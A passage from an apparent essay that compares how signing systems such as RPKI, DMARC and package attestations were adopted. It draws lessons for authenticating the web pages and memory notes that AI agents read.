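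A browser maker can also force a change of keys. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (3 December 2026) announced that Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities' keys that use the ECDSA P-256 algorithm from 15 March 2027. Visitors to sites that still depend on such a key will get a full-page warning. Google gave 102 days' notice, whereas ICANN gave 21 months for the new DNS root key and some routers still missed it. Google's decision will make it harder for ICANN to defend its plan to move the root to ECDSA P-256.

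### Signed internet routes

Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell one another which blocks of addresses they can reach. BGP does not check these announcements, so a network that announces somebody else's addresses, by mistake or on purpose, can divert traffic meant for those addresses. Under the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), the holder of an address block signs a record that names the network allowed to announce that block. Other networks download the records and compare announcements with them.

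The Internet Society's *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* explains that RPKI, like DNSSEC, depends on two groups: address holders must create the records, and networks must reject routes that contradict them. *RoVista+* (Chung, 2026) therefore measures these two steps separately.

In early 2026, 60.3% of routes matched a signed record, 2.0% contradicted one and 37.7% had none, according to APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026). The share that matched had risen by about six percentage points in a year. Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes, But Four Attack Classes Slip Right Past* (2026) cites a 29 June count in which 1,065,730 of 1,580,470 routes (67.4%) were covered. The counts come from different monitors, so the difference between them isn't a reliable measure of growth.

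Networks that filter routes using RPKI usually drop a route that contradicts a signed record and accept one that has no record, much as DNSSEC resolvers reject bogus answers and accept insecure ones. An address holder that names the wrong network in its record can therefore cut itself off, the same kind of risk that signing carries in DNSSEC. Large carriers have nevertheless started to filter. IPinfo's *RPKI Adoption Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that Sparkle, which carries traffic for other networks worldwide, began rejecting invalid routes in February 2026, joining Bell Canada and Deutsche Telekom.

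*Routing Security Update* (Gorman, 2026) lists education, outreach and requirements from service providers as reasons for the growth. The small number of participants probably also helped. The internet has about 1.6 million routes, compared with 159 million .com domains, and a large organisation can sign for many routes at once. Kentik found that new Chinese records raised coverage across the Asia-Pacific region from 55% to 77% in 2026. A carrier that filters also protects customers who have never heard of RPKI.

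The remaining routes may be harder to cover. *ru-RPKI-ready* (Gouda, Fontugne and Testart) reports significant barriers for important address holders. The signed records also cover only the network where a route begins, so another network can still falsely claim to be on the path to it. A newer type of record addresses this, but APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026) found it published for only about 0.5% of networks.

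### Signed email

With DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the sending domain signs each message and publishes the public key in the DNS. Because so few domains use DNSSEC, most of these keys probably come from unsigned DNS records. With SPF, the domain lists the servers that may send its mail. DMARC requires the domain verified by DKIM or SPF to match the one in the sender address that the reader sees. It also lets the domain owner tell mail providers what to do with messages that fail.

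These standards spread quickly once large mail providers demanded them. Google and Yahoo announced in October 2023 that anyone sending their users 5,000 or more messages a day would need all three from February 2024. Microsoft followed in May 2025 and France's La Poste in September, according to Red Sift's *How email authentication requirements are changing business communications in 2026* (2025). Gmail at first only delayed messages that broke the rules. It began permanently rejecting mail from repeat offenders in November 2025, according to DMARCguard's *Gmail & Yahoo Bulk-Sender Readiness*. The senders who pay for the set-up also benefit from it, because their mail is delivered.

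Slavin, in *Google & Yahoo's Bulk Sender Mandate*, cites industry figures that 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages reached Gmail users in 2024, a fall of 65%. Most such figures warrant some caution because they come from companies that sell email authentication. Still, a large effect is plausible because the providers could refuse delivery.

Public counts for 2026 mostly measure DMARC, so they don't show how many messages carry a valid DKIM signature. DMARCguard's *Google, Yahoo, and Microsoft DMARC Requirements* (2026) found a DMARC record on 30.4% of 5.49 million domains, but only 6.0% had a policy to reject mail that failed. Red Sift puts DMARC adoption at 16%. Internet Society (2026) reports 89.4% among the Microsoft 365 domains in one benchmark, adjusted for popularity. These figures come from very different sets of domains.

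Bulk senders can meet the providers' rules by publishing a DMARC record with a policy of no action, and most had no reason to go further. This helps explain why so few domain owners ask for rejection.

A spammer can register a domain and sign every message correctly. The signature is still useful because it lets a mail provider connect the message with that domain's earlier behaviour before deciding whether to deliver it.

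### Signed software

Programmers download ready-made code from online package registries. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) compares four of them using data up to the end of 2023.

| Registry | Policy on signing | Files or versions signed in 2023 | Signatures that verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central (Java) | Required | 97.1% | 72.9% |
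| Docker Hub (packaged applications) | Optional, with a dedicated tool | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI (Python) | Discouraged, then removed in May 2023 | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face (AI models) | None | 0.1% | 23.9% |

Maven's signing requirement produced many signatures, but more than a quarter failed verification, nearly always because of a problem with the public key, such as expiry. All the signatures made with Docker's signing tool were valid, but hardly anyone used it. Schorlemmer and colleagues found no significant rise in signing after major attacks or new government standards. Maintainers who had signed a package once were much more likely to sign it again, though they may already have cared more about security.

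Docker's tool was technically ambitious. It used The Update Framework, which divides authority among several keys and puts expiry dates and version numbers in its signed lists, so an attacker gains less from a stolen key or an old list. But customers had to switch the tool on, and ordinary downloads never used it. Docker (2026) reports that fewer than 0.05% of downloads relied on it, and has scheduled its complete shutdown for 8 December 2026.

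With Sigstore, a newer system, maintainers don't have to manage keys. The service that builds a package proves its identity, receives a short-lived certificate and signs an attestation of which project and build process produced the package. PyPI projects that publish in the standard automated way now sign attestations by default. Trail of Bits, which did much of the development, calls this default "a key design constraint" in *Attestations* (2024). Google's open-source security team paid for the implementation, according to PyPI (2024).

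In 2025, 17% of uploads to PyPI carried an attestation (PyPI, 2025). Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, found attestations on only 2.0% to 6.6% of packages across PyPI and three other registries. Active projects upload more often and are probably more likely to use automated publishing, which would explain much of the gap.

Checking is less common than signing. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) notes that NuGet, Microsoft's package system, does not enforce the registry's signatures during installation by default. Santos-Grueiro tested an optional check in pnpm, which installs JavaScript packages from the npm registry. The check rejects a release that has weaker evidence of origin than an earlier release of the same package.

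The check blocked 16 of the 1,000 most popular packages, 14 of them because of one legitimate security fix that a maintainer had published by hand. It could help only where an earlier release carried evidence, which was true of 17.5% of the attacked packages. It caught none of the 119 malicious versions that attackers published through projects' own approved publishing systems.

The same study evaluated a much simpler measure, waiting a day before installing any new release. In 12 reconstructed attacks with stolen credentials, this would have kept out 36 of 41 malicious releases, because registries usually removed them within hours. Agents' operators can't easily copy this, since nobody systematically looks for false web pages and takes them down.

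Attestations are also useful after an attack. *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* (Martin-Jones) reports that they helped investigators trace malicious activity when attackers compromised the Ultralytics package.

### Why some systems spread

Web certificates had automation, gatekeepers that could require them and an immediate benefit for the first sites to adopt them. None of the other systems had all three to the same degree, and some of them show that a system can succeed without all three or fail despite having one.

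Docker's tool made valid signatures easy to create but left signing optional, and automation alone was not enough to get people to sign. Maven Central got nearly everyone to sign without making it easy, but many of the signatures were useless. Automation therefore seems to matter more for whether signatures work than for whether people sign.

A gatekeeper gets others to sign when it controls something they need, such as access to Gmail inboxes or publication on Maven Central. Google did not penalize sites that ignored Signed HTTP Exchanges, and few adopted them.

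RPKI is the clearest exception. Its first signers gained little because few networks filtered out invalid routes, and no single company could force the rest to join. Adoption still passed 60%, most likely because a few carriers, registries and large address holders could act for many others. DNSSEC also made its best progress this way, through Comcast, Google and the Dutch and Swedish registries.

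Four systems are too few to separate these causes, especially because the causes overlap. But the comparison suggests that a system in which strangers must sign data and check signatures need not progress as slowly as DNSSEC did.

### A private memory and the open web

A private memory store avoids most of the adoption problem. One operator signs and checks the notes, so v is 1 from the first day and a mistake affects only that operator's agents and users.

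Operators may still ignore advice to sign agent memory. Docker's customers left an optional protection switched off, and in Schorlemmer and colleagues' data, standards and publicity didn't change what people did. The makers of memory products are in a better position because they could turn on a MAC for every note by default.

On the open web, publishers and agents would each wait for the other to start, as with DNSSEC. The companies that run popular agents and search engines could require signatures, but they have less leverage than Gmail. A shop that wants agents to buy from it would probably sign if they did. But a volunteer who maintains a software manual has little to lose if agents skip it, and the agent's user gets a worse answer.

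Signing may be easier to introduce through publishing platforms. The Internet Security Research Group credits Squarespace and Shopify, which host other people's websites and shops, with much of the growth that took Let's Encrypt to a million certificates a day in 2018. Such platforms could also sign their customers' pages, although the signature might then identify only the platform.

Chrome's gradual approach would also suit agents. An agent could begin by recording whether a page has a valid signature, and later require one for risky actions. But signatures add little to HTTPS when an agent fetches a page directly, which makes it harder to persuade publishers to sign their pages.

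### Authentic data and correct data

The largest difference between DNS records and the material agents read is that a domain's owner decides what its DNS records contain. If the owner of example.org publishes the address 192.0.2.7, that is the domain's address, so an authentic answer is also correct unless the owner made a mistake. But a clinic that signs a page about a medicine does not decide which dose is safe, so the page can be authentic and still be false or hostile.

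A resolver also knows in advance which zone must have signed an answer. No single party has authority over what dose is safe for a child, so an agent has to decide which signers to believe. Certificate authorities have a similar problem with 192.168.0.1, an address that many separate home networks use. Thompson and colleagues explain that it has no single owner whom an authority could verify.

Email and software signing are better precedents than DNSSEC, because a correctly signed message can be spam and a correctly attested package can contain malware. Mail providers and package registries therefore still need filters, records of past conduct and people who remove harmful items. An agent's operator would need similar safeguards for web pages and the agent's notes, and would also have to judge which publishers are reliable on which subjects.

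DNS caches also pass on signed records unchanged, while agents summarise and combine what they read. Even a small change can invalidate a signature, as when a mailing list adds a line to the end of a DKIM-signed email. In software releases, Solarin and colleagues found automated processes that edited a package's source code before publishing, so the attestation pointed to an earlier version than the one in the package. When they tried to rebuild packages from public source code and match the results, using the attestations raised the success rate by at most 3.6 percentage points.

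Rebuilding a package gives an outsider a definite result to compare. But a language model may summarise the same document differently each time, so a verifier can't confirm a summary by generating it again. A lineage like MemLineage's can link the summary to its source, but someone has to compare the two texts to check whether the summary is faithful.
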